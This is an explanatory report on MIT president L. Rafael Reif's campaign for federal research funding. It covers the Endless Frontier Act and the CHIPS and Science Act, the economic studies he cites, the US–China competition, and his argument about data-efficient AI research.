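# L. Rafael Reif's advocacy for federal research funding and the CHIPS and Science Act

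## Who is Rafael Reif, and what did he ask Congress to do?

L. Rafael Reif is an electrical engineer who was president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2012 to 2022 and remains a professor there. From 2018 he campaigned for the US government to spend much more on scientific research, and to direct part of the money to technologies in which China was catching up or pulling ahead. The campaign came to centre on the Endless Frontier Act, a 2020 bill that proposed $100 billion for research and related work in fields such as artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing. After two years of rewriting, the bill became the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Joe Biden signed in August 2022. The other half provides $52 billion for the US semiconductor industry.

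### Kinds of research, and kinds of money

Basic research seeks fundamental knowledge, whether or not anyone has a use for it in mind. Some of it is curiosity-driven, meaning scientists choose questions only because they are scientifically interesting. Use-inspired basic research is just as fundamental, but scientists choose questions whose answers would help solve a known practical problem. In *How to Build Upon Vannevar Bush’s “Wild Garden” to Cultivate Solutions*, Reif (2021) used Bell Labs, the telephone company's former research arm, as his model of use-inspired research. The physicists behind the transistor studied basic questions about matter, and their work won a Nobel Prize, but they also wanted to replace vacuum tubes, which were unreliable and used too much energy. Reif thought the United States had largely given up civilian research of this sort when the big industrial laboratories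 declined, and that universities had not taken it up.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that funds most non-medical basic research at universities. Scientists send it proposals, other scientists review them, and NSF staff use those reviews to decide what to fund. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's agency for ambitious research, gives its programme managers far more freedom to choose projects and steer them towards a set goal.

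Congress also handles money in two steps. An authorization is a law that sets up a programme and states the most that Congress intends to spend on it. An appropriation is a law that provides the money, usually one year at a time. Congress can authorize billions and then appropriate only a fraction of them. When the 2020 bill appeared, the Computing Research Association noted in *New Legislation Proposes Major Reorganization of NSF* that funding was "not a given" even if the bill became law.

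### The report that gave the bill its name

Vannevar Bush, a former vice president and dean of engineering at MIT, ran the US government's scientific work during the Second World War. Before the war, American universities had concentrated on teaching, Europe had led academic science, and the federal government had paid for "practically no research" (Reif and McRobbie, 2020, *The U.S. must not stop investing in scientific research*). During the war, academic scientists working for the government helped develop microwave radar and the atomic bomb and mass-produce penicillin. In 1945 Bush delivered his report *Science, the Endless Frontier* to President Harry Truman.

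Bush wanted the federal government to keep paying for research in university laboratories after the war. He argued that new products depend on new principles, which come from basic research. He thought universities were the right place for this research because they faced less pressure for quick results than company laboratories and also trained the next generation of scientists. And the United States could no longer rely on Europe, which lay in ruins, for basic science.

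Many academics disliked the idea. In the National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020), a record of a symposium held for the report's 75th anniversary, Reif notes that researchers feared federal money would bring federal interference. Congress took five years to create NSF and altered or rejected many of Bush's specific proposals, but his central bargain survived. The federal government is now the largest funder of basic research in the United States, and universities carry out more of it than anyone else. Since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities have also been able to own and license what their researchers discover with federal money.

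Reif wanted to keep this system and add to it. He described Bush's vision as a "wild garden", in which scientists plant whatever interests them and nobody draws up a plan. He said the country still needed the garden, but also needed something like a farm, where people work together to grow selected ideas for a purpose.

### From an op-ed to a proposal

Reif opened his campaign in August 2018 with an article in the *New York Times*, which MIT News' *President Reif urges “farsighted national strategy” to address China competition* summarises. He accepted that the United States should act firmly against industrial espionage and the theft of intellectual property, but thought defence alone would neither stop China's rise nor secure America's own success. He warned that China would probably become the most advanced technological nation in "not much more than a decade" unless the United States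 responded. *China’s Challenge Is America’s Opportunity*, from the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, quotes his line that a country that merely tried to "double-lock all our doors" would end in mediocrity. At this stage he proposed only a general remedy, a national strategy built on federally funded university research.

MIT began working on what became the science part of the law in late 2018, according to MIT News' *Reif, Zuber attend signing of CHIPS and Science bill*. The first public sign of a bill came on 5 November 2019, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate Democratic minority leader, spoke at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had set up. *Schumer Floats Proposal for Major New Research-Funding Entity* (Thomas, 2019) reported that he proposed a new "National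 Science and Technology Foundation", which would spend $100 billion over five years on research in AI, quantum computing, robotics and 5G telecommunications. Schumer pictured it as a "subsidiary" of NSF with its own board of directors, working alongside DARPA, but said that he and his allies had not settled the structure. He had taken advice from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who chaired the commission.

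By the end of January 2020, people in Washington were discussing a different arrangement, a new directorate (main division) inside NSF. Schmidt and two other witnesses backed the idea when asked at a House Science Committee hearing on 29 January. About two weeks later, Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, recommended it to the House Intelligence Committee.

On 26 February 2020, Reif gave the opening talk at the National Academy of Sciences' anniversary event for Bush's report, then went straight to testify before the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. MIT News' *President Reif testifies before Congress on U.S. competitiveness* reports that he called for a "visible, focused, and sustained" federal programme at both. He also told the scientists that the humanities and social sciences should be part of the new directorate's work from the start, because the technologies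 would have social consequences.

The testimony is the fullest early statement of what Reif wanted from Congress. In *House Committee on Ways and Means*, Reif (2020) asked for a research programme aimed at key technologies and described the directorate as "one promising proposal" for running it. The directorate would identify those technologies, direct fundamental research towards them, and have the authority to operate more like DARPA. It could fund other agencies, universities, and consortia that included companies. Reif said in his spoken summary that the scale should be "more akin" to the Apollo programme, and added in the written version that the money should not come from deep cuts to existing science.

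He also wanted scholarships and fellowships to draw American students into the key fields, and green cards "as a matter of course" for foreigners who completed advanced studies in the country. His last requests concerned turning discoveries into products. Reif uses "tough tech" for science-based products, usually including hardware, that take too long and cost too much to develop for most venture investors. MIT had set up an organisation, The Engine, to give companies working on such products money, space and technical help. Reif asked the committee whether tax policy could create more patient capital, which is investment that can wait many years for a return, and he suggested pilot programmes to help university spin-offs survive their early years.

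### What the 2020 bill contained

Schumer and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Endless Frontier Act in the Senate on 21 May 2020. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced the House version the next day. AAU's *Revised Summary of Endless Frontier Act S3832* and Ambrose's *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology* (2020) describe the act's terms in detail.

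The bill would have renamed NSF the National Science and Technology Foundation and given it a technology directorate under a deputy director of its own, whom the president would appoint. The directorate could work in no more than ten technology areas at once, and the agency would review the choice every four years. The opening list was:

- AI, including machine learning
- semiconductors, high-performance computing and other advanced hardware
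- quantum computers and quantum information
- robots, automation and new manufacturing methods
- prevention of natural and man-made disasters
- advanced communications
- biotechnology, genomics and synthetic biology
- cybersecurity and data storage and management
- advanced energy
- materials science relevant to the other nine

That is a broad definition of focus. A year later, Reif wrote that Congress might refine or shorten the Senate's list but should certainly not lengthen it.

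The bill would have allowed the directorate to work like DARPA but not required it to. Its staff "may include" programme managers with a role similar to DARPA's, and the directorate would have had special powers to hire them. It could have used DARPA's procedures, NSF's peer review, both or neither to choose what to fund. Congressional leaders would have picked eight members of a 12-member advisory board, and the agency's director the other four. The board would have had no say over grants.

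The bill authorized $100 billion for the directorate over five years, starting at $2 billion in fiscal year 2021 and reaching $35 billion in each of the last two years. It also fixed minimum shares for particular uses:

| Use | Minimum share | Amount if Congress funded all $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| University technology centres | 35% | $35 billion |
| NSF's existing research directorates, for basic questions bearing on the ten areas | 15% | $15 billion |
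| Scholarships, fellowships and traineeships | 15% | $15 billion |
| Test beds and fabrication facilities | 10% | $10 billion |
| Moving technology from laboratory to market | 5% | $5 billion |

Those minimums add up to 80%, so the directorate would have had a free hand with at most a fifth of its budget.

Two clauses protected the rest of NSF. The directorate would get no funding in any year when the rest of the agency's budget failed to keep up with inflation, and officials could not move money into it from other parts of NSF.

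A separate $10 billion over five years would fund regional technology hubs, which the Commerce Department would run. The money would go to 10 to 15 consortia of universities, state and local governments and economic development bodies, in places that had clear potential but were not yet leading technology centres. Each consortium would have to contribute 10% of the total at first, rising to 25% by the fourth year.

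NSF's budget for fiscal year 2021 was just under $8.5 billion, according to FABBS's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Introduce Plan to Double NSF Funding, Add New Directorate* (2021). The new directorate would have averaged $20 billion a year, well over twice that amount, and about four times that amount at its peak. The 15% for existing directorates would have averaged $3 billion a year, more than a third of NSF's 2021 budget.

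### Selling the bill

Reif backed the bill within days. In *Is the 'endless frontier' at an end?*, published in *The Hill* on 1 June 2020, Reif (2020) called it "the blueprint the moment demands". He expected scientists to object that a technology directorate would damage NSF's older mission, and answered that it was a "natural complement" to curiosity-driven work, which the bill was designed to protect. On 23 July he and Michael McRobbie published an article in the *Chicago Tribune*. McRobbie was president of Indiana University, in Young's home state, and chaired AAU's board, so the argument no longer came from MIT alone. In December, Reif was again pressing Congress to build up American science rather than rely on blocking China's access to technology (*Investing Domestically to Compete Globally*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2020).

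By July 2021 the Senate had passed a much-altered version of the Endless Frontier Act, and Reif was arguing over details. He called the act "far from perfect" but thought it got the fundamentals right. Reif and Zuber attended the ceremony in August 2022 when Biden signed the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act, and Reif met the president afterwards with a small group made up mostly of corporate chief executives. He and the investor Stephen Schwarzman then urged Congress to appropriate the money it had just authorized.

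In April 2026, Reif was still asking the government to invest in basic research, treat universities as partners, "stop attacking immigrants", and support inventions for longer so that they do not end up in China (NPR, 2026). By then he had turned the last request into a definite plan. *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (Reif, 2026) proposed a government corporation, with a board insulated from elections, that would invest in tough-tech companies and lend to them.

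### How much of the law was his doing?

MIT's news office says that Reif's ideas "helped shape aspects of the bill". The university is describing its own president, but the wording is modest, and the office also credits Zuber and two MIT economists, Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, whose book *Jumpstarting America* caught the attention of policymakers working on the bill.

The February testimony and the May bill both include the directorate, the DARPA-style powers, the student support and the help in getting inventions to market, though the bill leaves out the green cards and the tax changes. Most of what they share was already in Schumer's November 2019 speech, which had the $100 billion, the list of technologies, the student funding and the test beds. Between the speech and the bill, the structure changed from a subsidiary with its own board to a directorate inside NSF. Nobody has said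 publicly who suggested this. Ambrose (2021), in *Halftime for R&D Push as Senate Passes Endless Frontier Bill*, wrote that it "remains opaque" how the bill came to focus on NSF, and noted that the bill resembled a National Technology Foundation that the AI commission had proposed. On that evidence, Schmidt, who chaired the commission and whose advice Schumer acknowledged, is at least as likely as Reif to have suggested the change.

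The senators give yet another account, tracing the bill to a conversation in the Senate gym about how to respond to China. BloombergQuint's *Gym Discussion Forges Unusual Senate Alliance to Pass China Bill* recounts that conversation without mentioning Reif. In an interview with Schneider (2024), *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)*, Young said that he wrote the act with Schumer and that the idea came partly from his dealings with the Trump administration, including senior people in the State Department. These accounts don't rule out a role for Reif. Politicians rarely share authorship with a university president, and although the gym conversation explains why the two senators wanted a bill, it doesn't explain why the bill put a directorate in NSF. The dates don't settle who came first either. Science Societies' *Endless Frontiers Act reimagines National Science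 Foundation* described the bill as more than a year of work by the two senators, which puts their start in early 2019 or before, close to when MIT says its own work began.

Accounts from outside MIT confirm only Reif's public role. Physics Today's *Senate fast tracks a bill to boost domestic technological innovation* presents him as a defender of the bill who wrote a rebuttal to its critics. He has described himself the same way. In 2021 he wrote that he had been "a vocal supporter" of the act. When he recommended the directorate to Congress, three months before the bill existed, he did not call the idea his own.

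## Why does he say federally funded research keeps the United States competitive?

Reif's argument has changed little since 2018. In outline:

1. New industries grow out of new science.
2. Companies pay for too little of the long-range research that produces it.
3. In the United States, universities do more of this research than anyone else, and the federal government is its largest funder.
4. China is catching up in science and already leads in making many advanced products.
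5. The United States therefore can't stay ahead just by blocking China. It has to invest at home.

Reif (2025) supports the first step in *America's Coming Brain Drain* by listing technologies that began in American university laboratories, including the internet, the neural networks behind generative AI, CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. In his April 2026 essay, he adds an argument from the economic historian Joel Mokyr. For centuries people made iron without metallurgy and farmed without soil science. Technology began to drive steady growth only once people understood why their methods worked, because then they could keep improving them.

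Companies fund university research, but in The Boston Globe's *MIT’s Ex-President Says Universities Need a Better message* (2026), Reif says they choose work that fits their own road maps. He thinks new industries come from more exploratory work. Like Bush, he thinks universities are the right place for that work partly because students learn to do research there.

In 2021 Reif accepted rules on disclosing foreign gifts and contracts, and narrow limits on sharing sensitive research. But he thought broad barriers would hurt the United States more than China. He compared them to trying to win a race by "tripping up your opponent". By May 2025 he was calling the effort to hold China back "ultimately futile", citing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which had built a strong model despite American limits on chip exports.

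The weakest step in Reif's argument is the first, that leading in science leads to leading in industry. By his own account, China took the lead in electric vehicles and batteries while its leaders still considered basic science a national weakness. He also names three technologies that Americans invented and China now dominates: lithium iron phosphate batteries, solar panels and the laser sensors used in self-driving cars. Leading the science behind an industry is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for leading the industry. Reif recognizes this, so he asks for more than research money.

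### How close is China?

According to Reif's 2026 essay, the United States spent $78 billion on basic research in university and government laboratories in 2023, and China spent $57 billion. China's spending had nearly quadrupled in ten years, growing about 15% a year. If that pace continued and American spending stayed flat, China would catch up in about two years and three months.

That calculation depends on the growth rates assumed, so it is not a forecast. If American spending grew by 5% a year, China would need about three and a half years instead. China's growth could also slow, although its draft budget for 2026 raises central government spending on basic research by 16.3%.

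The $57 billion also depends on how yuan are converted into dollars. Reif uses a figure adjusted for purchasing power parity, which compares what each currency buys at home. Salaries and buildings cost less in China, so this method gives a higher total than the market exchange rate would. That is reasonable, since a Chinese laboratory can hire more people for the same money. But the adjustment reflects prices across the whole economy, and some research equipment isn't cheaper in China. An imported microscope costs about the same in Shanghai as in Boston, so the comparison probably overstates China's research spending a little.

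Reif's measures of research quality also favour China. The Nature Index counts papers in prestigious science journals. Its top ten universities included five American and one Chinese in 2016, but nine Chinese in 2025. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, ranked China first for high-quality research in 66 of 74 important technologies in 2025. Both measure research rather than industry. Ranking by number of papers also favours very large universities, although China's rise from one to nine in under a decade is hard to explain by size alone.

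### Has Washington really cut back?

Reif often says that research and development (R&D) has fallen from over 10% of the federal budget in the mid-1960s to 3% today. When he makes this point in his May 2025 essay, he also concedes that R&D spending has risen after inflation. Its share fell because the rest of the budget grew faster, largely through pensions and health care, so the decline doesn't show that scientists have less money.

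In 2020, Reif testified to Congress that non-defence R&D had held steady for more than 35 years at 10% to 12% of non-defence discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. Its share had peaked at about 25% in the early 1960s, so most of the fall happened decades ago.

Reif's case is stronger when federal R&D is measured as a share of GDP. Atkinson (2026), in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5*, puts it at 1.86% in 1964 and about 0.62% now. But the 1960s are an awkward benchmark because the peak was mostly in spending on rockets and weapons, rather than on the university science Reif wants to expand. Much of the decline came when Congress cut military and space research after the Moon landing and the build-up of nuclear forces, and universities have since received a growing share of what remains.

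Reif cites figures showing that the federal government's share of academic research funding fell from 61% in 2012 to 55% in 2021, while the universities' own share rose from 21% to 25%. He also notes that in 2021 the United States ranked 23rd of 32 countries in academic R&D spending as a share of GDP.

### What the economic studies found

In May 2025 Reif cited three studies to show that federal research money pays off. The most important, *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. It examines how federal research spending affects business productivity, meaning how much companies produce from a given amount of labour and capital.

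Congress may spend more on research for reasons that also affect the economy, so simply comparing research spending with productivity over time could mislead. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore reviewed the major postwar changes in R&D appropriations at five agencies: the Defense and Energy departments, NASA, NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They picked out those that were largely unexpected and that other economic events didn't seem to explain, then tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each one.

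When extra non-defence money raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1%, business productivity rose by about 0.2%, though the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Some of the gain was indirect, because states and cities also built more schools, roads and power systems. After removing the effect of that infrastructure, the economists estimated the direct gain at about 0.11%, or 0.06% for a 1% rise in the non-defence stock alone. That stock averaged 3.9% of GDP, so each extra dollar of research capital yielded roughly $1.50 of extra output a year (0.06 ÷ 0.039). The economists' own estimates of the return range from 140% to 210%.

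In the May 2023 version of their study, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on government-funded research at 150% to 300%. In *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains* (2024), they credited government research with roughly a quarter of postwar productivity growth. By December 2025 they had revised that share to at least a fifth, the figure Reif uses.

Reif overstated the case when he wrote that government research had yielded a far greater return than either infrastructure or private R&D. Fieldhouse and Mertens support him on infrastructure, but in *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025) they concluded that their high estimates of the return on public R&D were broadly in line with existing estimates for private research, once the private estimates include the benefits to other firms.

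The study also covers much more than university science. Most of the extra non-defence money went to NASA, followed by NIH. The results for defence research were inconclusive. Higher American productivity does not by itself show a lead over China, because the study does not cover how much Chinese companies gained from the same research.

In the 2025 follow-up, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that productivity would be 0.2% to 0.4% higher after seven years or more if Congress provided all the R&D money that the CHIPS and Science Act authorized. In an economy of about $28 trillion, that is very roughly $55 billion to $115 billion a year. This would be a good return, but not enough by itself to decide a competition between two superpowers.

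Reif also cites a second study, a 2020 paper by Babina, He and colleagues. He wrote that it found researchers who suffered large federal cuts to be 80% less likely to launch a high-tech startup. That figure comes from the version published in 2023, *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, and isn't in the 2020 version, *The Color of Money*. *The Color of Money* used a different method and estimated that a 10% increase in the average federal share of a researcher's funding raised the chance of high-tech entrepreneurship by 46%.

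For that version they followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017. Around 1,300 of them depended on federal programmes whose funding suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered. The economists compared this group with people in fields that had no such cut. The yearly chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company fell by 0.18 percentage points, against an average of 0.23%, which gives the 80% figure. The margin of error is wide, and the true fall could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.33 points.

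The same cuts roughly doubled a researcher's chance of being named on a patent. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality, and companies more often owned them. Babina and colleagues think the main reason is that researchers turned to private funders, who usually claim rights to the results, whereas federal grants leave researchers free to start their own companies. If so, the source of the money matters as well as the amount, which supports Reif's argument that business can't simply replace federal funding. Babina and colleagues roughly estimate that similar cuts for all American university researchers would mean about 1,000 fewer high-tech startups that year, or 2.4% of the national total.

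In the third study, *More than an Ivory Tower* (2021), Tartari and Stern compared changes in federal funding with new business registrations around universities in 34 states from 1988 to 2012. They estimated that an extra $1.56 million of federal research money at a university leads to one more successful startup nearby, meaning one that goes public or sells for more than $10 million. Research money for national laboratories had no such benefit. Other federal money for universities produced more new businesses, but weaker ones on average.

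This supports Reif's preference for universities, but the $1.56 million figure should be interpreted carefully. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Universities Catalyze Entrepreneurial Culture* explains that the economists judged quality with a model that predicts a company's growth from features at its founding, such as how it incorporates, rather than by counting successes. The figure also can't apply to all federal research money. Universities receive more than $30 billion a year, which at that rate would yield about 19,000 such companies annually, far more than the country has ever produced. Stern works at MIT, and the paper endorses the Endless Frontier Act.

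Research beyond these three papers also supports the broad finding. *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited*, a 2026 survey of the field by Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari, concludes that economists have established the economic benefits of university research on average. Economists know much less about why it succeeds in some places and fails in others.

### Choosing some of the questions

Reif describes two kinds of science, the wild garden and the farm, which differ in who chooses the research questions. By that distinction, Bell Labs' development of the transistor belonged to the farm. He thought each kind needed the other, but that the American system had the balance wrong.

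In *Strong universities make for a strong United States* (Reif, 2024), he proposed that universities take over the role Bell Labs once played. His other model is the Radiation Laboratory, which developed more than 100 radar systems at MIT during the Second World War. Bell Labs had a telephone company as a ready customer and the Radiation Laboratory had the armed forces, but a university working on a national priority usually has no such customer.

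Reif usually says that funding should match the threat from China, and that Congress should begin by paying for what it authorized in 2022. He has not said how much money would be enough. In NPR's *Former MIT president says the US is losing the innovation race* (2026), he compared the moment to 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked the country into spending more on science, and said it wasn't enough "to just keep treading water".

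### Keeping the people

China has more than four times the population of the United States, and in 2022 it awarded over 53,000 doctorates in science and engineering, while the United States awarded fewer than 45,000. Reif concludes that the United States can't compete by relying only on home-grown scientists. International students earn 64% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences, 57% in engineering and 54% in mathematics and statistics.

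Most Chinese doctoral students want to stay in the United States. Reif told Congress in 2020 that 84% were still in the country five years after finishing. This is why he has asked for green cards, which let foreigners live and work in the country permanently. He also cites an estimate that a quarter of American startups worth $1 billion or more have a founder who first came as an international student.

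Reif sees attracting talent and funding research as one problem. In *Trump's cuts threaten US lead in science and technology* (2025), he argued that the best students come because American universities do the most advanced science, so the country will keep or lose the students and the science together. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Higher Education Webinar* (July 2025), he warned that two more years of the deep cuts then under discussion would do permanent damage, because universities couldn't easily rebuild laboratories after closing them and laying off experienced staff.

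Reif has weaker evidence that scientists are already leaving in large numbers. He cites a CNN count of at least 85 researchers who moved from the United States to Chinese institutions after the start of 2024, which is tiny compared with the number of doctorates awarded each year, even if some of the 85 are leading researchers. He also cites a poll in *Nature* in which three-quarters of respondents were considering leaving, but many of them may never do so.

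A better sign of change comes from *The Economist*'s analysis of researchers at a leading AI conference who had taken their first degrees in China. Only a third had stayed there in 2019, compared with more than two-thirds in 2025. American visa policy may explain some of the increase, and so may the improvement in Chinese universities, which a more generous green card policy wouldn't reverse.

### Paying for the slow part

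In 2001 the company A123 grew out of the laboratory of MIT professor Yet-Ming Chiang. It was the first to sell a better type of lithium-ion battery for electric vehicles. Too few Americans were buying electric cars for A123 to make a profit, and it went bankrupt in 2012. A Chinese car-parts company bought it, and China now dominates the manufacture of lithium-ion batteries. Reif thinks the United States should have supported the technology until it could survive on its own.

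He blames a shortage of patient capital. In his 2025 essay he noted that 39% of American venture capital went to software startups and 2% to energy startups. A software company can start selling quickly and cheaply, but a tough-tech company may have to invent its manufacturing process as well as its product, find suppliers for parts nobody makes, and spend years and billions of dollars on a first commercial plant.

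MIT founded The Engine in 2016 to support such companies until ordinary investors would take over. Reif's favourite example is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which wants to generate electricity by fusing light atoms. Its main invention is a powerful superconducting magnet that confines the extremely hot fuel in a smaller machine. Nobody made such magnets, so the company had to build its own factory. It has since raised $3 billion, and Google has agreed to buy half the power from its first large plant, in Virginia. This shows that early support can attract private money. It is still unknown whether that support can produce a new industry, since the company didn't expect the plant to run until the early 2030s.

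In April 2026 Reif proposed doing the same thing nationally, through a government corporation. This is an independent body that Congress sets up with a public purpose but that can earn its own revenue, like the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exporters when private lenders won't. The new corporation would:

- identify critical technologies and look out for startups in entirely new fields
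- invest in companies, lend to them and guarantee their loans while they build prototypes and first factories or expand production
- arrange for the government to commit in advance to buying a product
- help companies through federal and state regulation, and advise Congress on taxes

Business leaders, investors and academics would sit on the corporation's board for fixed terms that didn't follow the political calendar. Reif wants it to operate like a venture capital fund, expecting many of its investments to fail and a few successes to make up for them. If something couldn't be made in the United States, the corporation would try to have it made in an allied country.

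The advance purchases may be the most useful part, because A123 had a good battery but too few customers. A guaranteed buyer would have addressed that problem, while more patient investors would only have let the company wait longer for customers.

Political influence on funding is harder to remove. Reif gives the example of Sublime Systems, a low-carbon cement company that came out of The Engine. The Energy Department awarded it $87 million in 2024 under Biden and cancelled the grant in 2025 under Trump, and the company paused construction of its first factory. Fixed terms would protect the board from a new president, but Congress would still have to provide the money. Congress had already authorized NSF to help launch organisations like The Engine, but as of May 2025 had given it no money to do so.

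Reif also objects to the government's recent stake in the chipmaker Intel, because a government that both owns and regulates companies has a conflict of interest. The corporation he proposes would also invest in companies. An independent board and a focus on startups would reduce the conflict but not eliminate it.

### Is more science enough?

Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, criticized the basic reasoning when the Endless Frontier Act appeared. In *The Science Policy We Deserve* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020), he argued that science reaches people through companies, institutions and markets, and takes on their faults. America had led the world in science for 70 years while many of its regions lost their industry and secure jobs. He also thought the bill misunderstood DARPA. In his view, DARPA succeeds because the military has definite problems to solve and then tests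 and uses the results, while a university programme at NSF would have no such user.

Atkinson, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wants the government to add about $90 billion a year to current research budgets. But he calls extra money "necessary but not sufficient" and thinks the present system helps China. Scientists publish basic research openly, so most of the benefit of one country's spending goes to other countries, and Chinese companies can use American discoveries without paying for them. Engineering, which a country needs to turn ideas into products, gets only 15.6% of federal research support. South Korea devotes 29% of its government R&D to industrial technology, compared with 1% in the United States.

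Atkinson overstates part of this. His description of China as a free rider that leaves basic research to others is hard to reconcile with a budget that nearly quadrupled in a decade. Laboratories also produce more than published knowledge. Tartari and Stern found new companies close to the universities that received the money, and other countries can't acquire trained researchers by reading papers. But the batteries and solar panels on Reif's list are good evidence for Atkinson's main point.

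Reif agrees with much of it. He told Congress in 2020, in nearly Atkinson's words, that leading in research was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for prosperity and security, and his plans for patient capital are meant to supply what research alone does not. He and Atkinson disagree about how to spend new research money. Atkinson would tie all of it to industries that matter for national power, and give most of it to institutions that work closely with companies. Reif wants more for curiosity-driven science as well. The three studies Reif cites can't show which approach is better, because none of them compares the returns on curiosity-driven research with those on research aimed at a chosen problem.

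## What did he argue about artificial intelligence?

Reif's usual example of research aimed at a chosen problem is work on AI systems that learn from far less data. He wants the government to fund it because he thinks China has more training data. He made this argument in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and it is specific enough to check against what has happened since.

### Machines that learn like toddlers

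The argument first appears in Reif's February 2020 testimony to Congress. He said that AI needed massive amounts of data, and that China had an edge because it had more people and fewer legal limits on using information about them. But if Americans invented algorithms that needed much less data, he said, "that Chinese advantage vanishes". Reif distinguished inventing such algorithms from merely improving existing ones, and thought universities were the most likely place for that work.

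In June 2020 Reif added a second benefit, less pressure to weaken privacy and civil liberties in the search for training data. A year later, in *How to Build Upon Vannevar Bush’s “Wild Garden”* (2021), he suggested a way to do it. Scientists could study how young children learn, such as how they recognise a cat without having seen a thousand of them, then try to give computers some of the same ability. By October 2023 he was more guarded about China, referring only to its "perceived greater access to data". He also added that such an advance could make AI cheaper and more widely available.

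Even if the research succeeded, the last step of the argument doesn't quite follow. Scientists usually publish better algorithms, and Chinese laboratories can read the papers as soon as American ones can. A machine that learns well from a thousand examples may also learn even better from a million, in which case the country with more data keeps some of its lead.

Reif also assumed that the data that matters is about a country's own people. That was reasonable for face recognition or shopping recommendations, which learn from records of how people look and behave. But large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text on the web. Companies in any country can collect most of that text, so a large population and weak privacy laws help much less.

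By late 2026 Chinese companies were short of a kind of data that comes from the United States, which is close to the reverse of the situation Reif described. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes their use of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking this. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of the two companies' safeguards, according to one of the newspaper's unnamed sources.

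### Did AI learn to need less?

AI advanced mostly by using more data and computing power. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), in runs that can last more than 100 days. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Large models can learn many new tasks from a handful of examples, which is part of what Reif wanted, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

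Data did become a problem, but for a different reason. Leading researchers say developers have already used up the best human-written text, and the research group Epoch AI projects that the supply of human-written text could run out between 2026 and 2032. AI-written text hasn't replaced it. According to Stanford HAI, mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human-written text alone.

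Careful selection of data has worked better. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built its Olmo 3 models by removing duplicates and choosing good text, and used far fewer tokens than the leading companies. One version has about a ninetieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI generously calls their results comparable on several tests, but on a 2025 mathematics competition for high-school students, Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7%, so Olmo 3 got three times as many answers wrong. That is still impressive for such a small model, but it comes from using existing methods more carefully, and Olmo 3 still needs vastly more language than a toddler hears.

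Meanwhile, Chinese models have nearly caught up. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by 2.7% on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the May 2023 gap at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points. The gap clearly narrowed, but the exact amount is uncertain because the two figures probably use different scales.

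China did this with much less private money, $12.4 billion in 2025 against $285.9 billion in the United States. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) estimates that Chinese government funds also put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, so the gap in total funding is smaller. Even so, The Business Times calls China's ability to build competitive models at much lower cost a key advantage. Reif was right that efficiency would matter. He expected it to cancel out China's lead in data, but it has also helped China make up for America's lead in chips.

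### Why not leave AI to the companies?

Reif gave his fullest account of AI policy on 24 October 2023, at one of the AI Insight Forums that Schumer held for senators considering AI legislation. In *Statement of Rafael Reif, President Emeritus, MIT* (2023), he objected to relying on "a handful of strong and successful firms with their own business interests". He thought universities were especially important for studying problems that companies had less reason to tackle, such as why a model gives a particular answer, and for finding new approaches that moved the field forward "in leaps". His example of such an approach was again learning from less data.

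He thought academic researchers needed computing power most of all. He said even top universities couldn't meet the demand. This was one reason professors and students left for companies, he said, where they might not be free to pursue the same questions. He declined to name a figure for federal spending because he cared more about where the money went, and he warned against spreading it too thinly or spending it only on national security. Government laboratories could do more AI research, but he didn't think that would replace university work. He also wanted money for semiconductor research, and for social scientists and ethicists studying how people use AI and what it does to society.

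Universities now build almost none of the leading models. Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of notable models, and Stanford HAI counts 95 on it for 2025:

| Who built the model | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 87 | 91.6% |
| Companies and universities together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Universities alone | 1 | 1.1% |
| Others | 2 | 2.1% |

This is consistent with Reif's argument, which was about ideas and neglected problems rather than finished products, and in one respect it supports him. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and Stanford HAI notes that this makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. If a few companies build nearly everything and disclose little, independent research becomes more valuable but also harder, and grants alone won't give researchers access to the companies' models.

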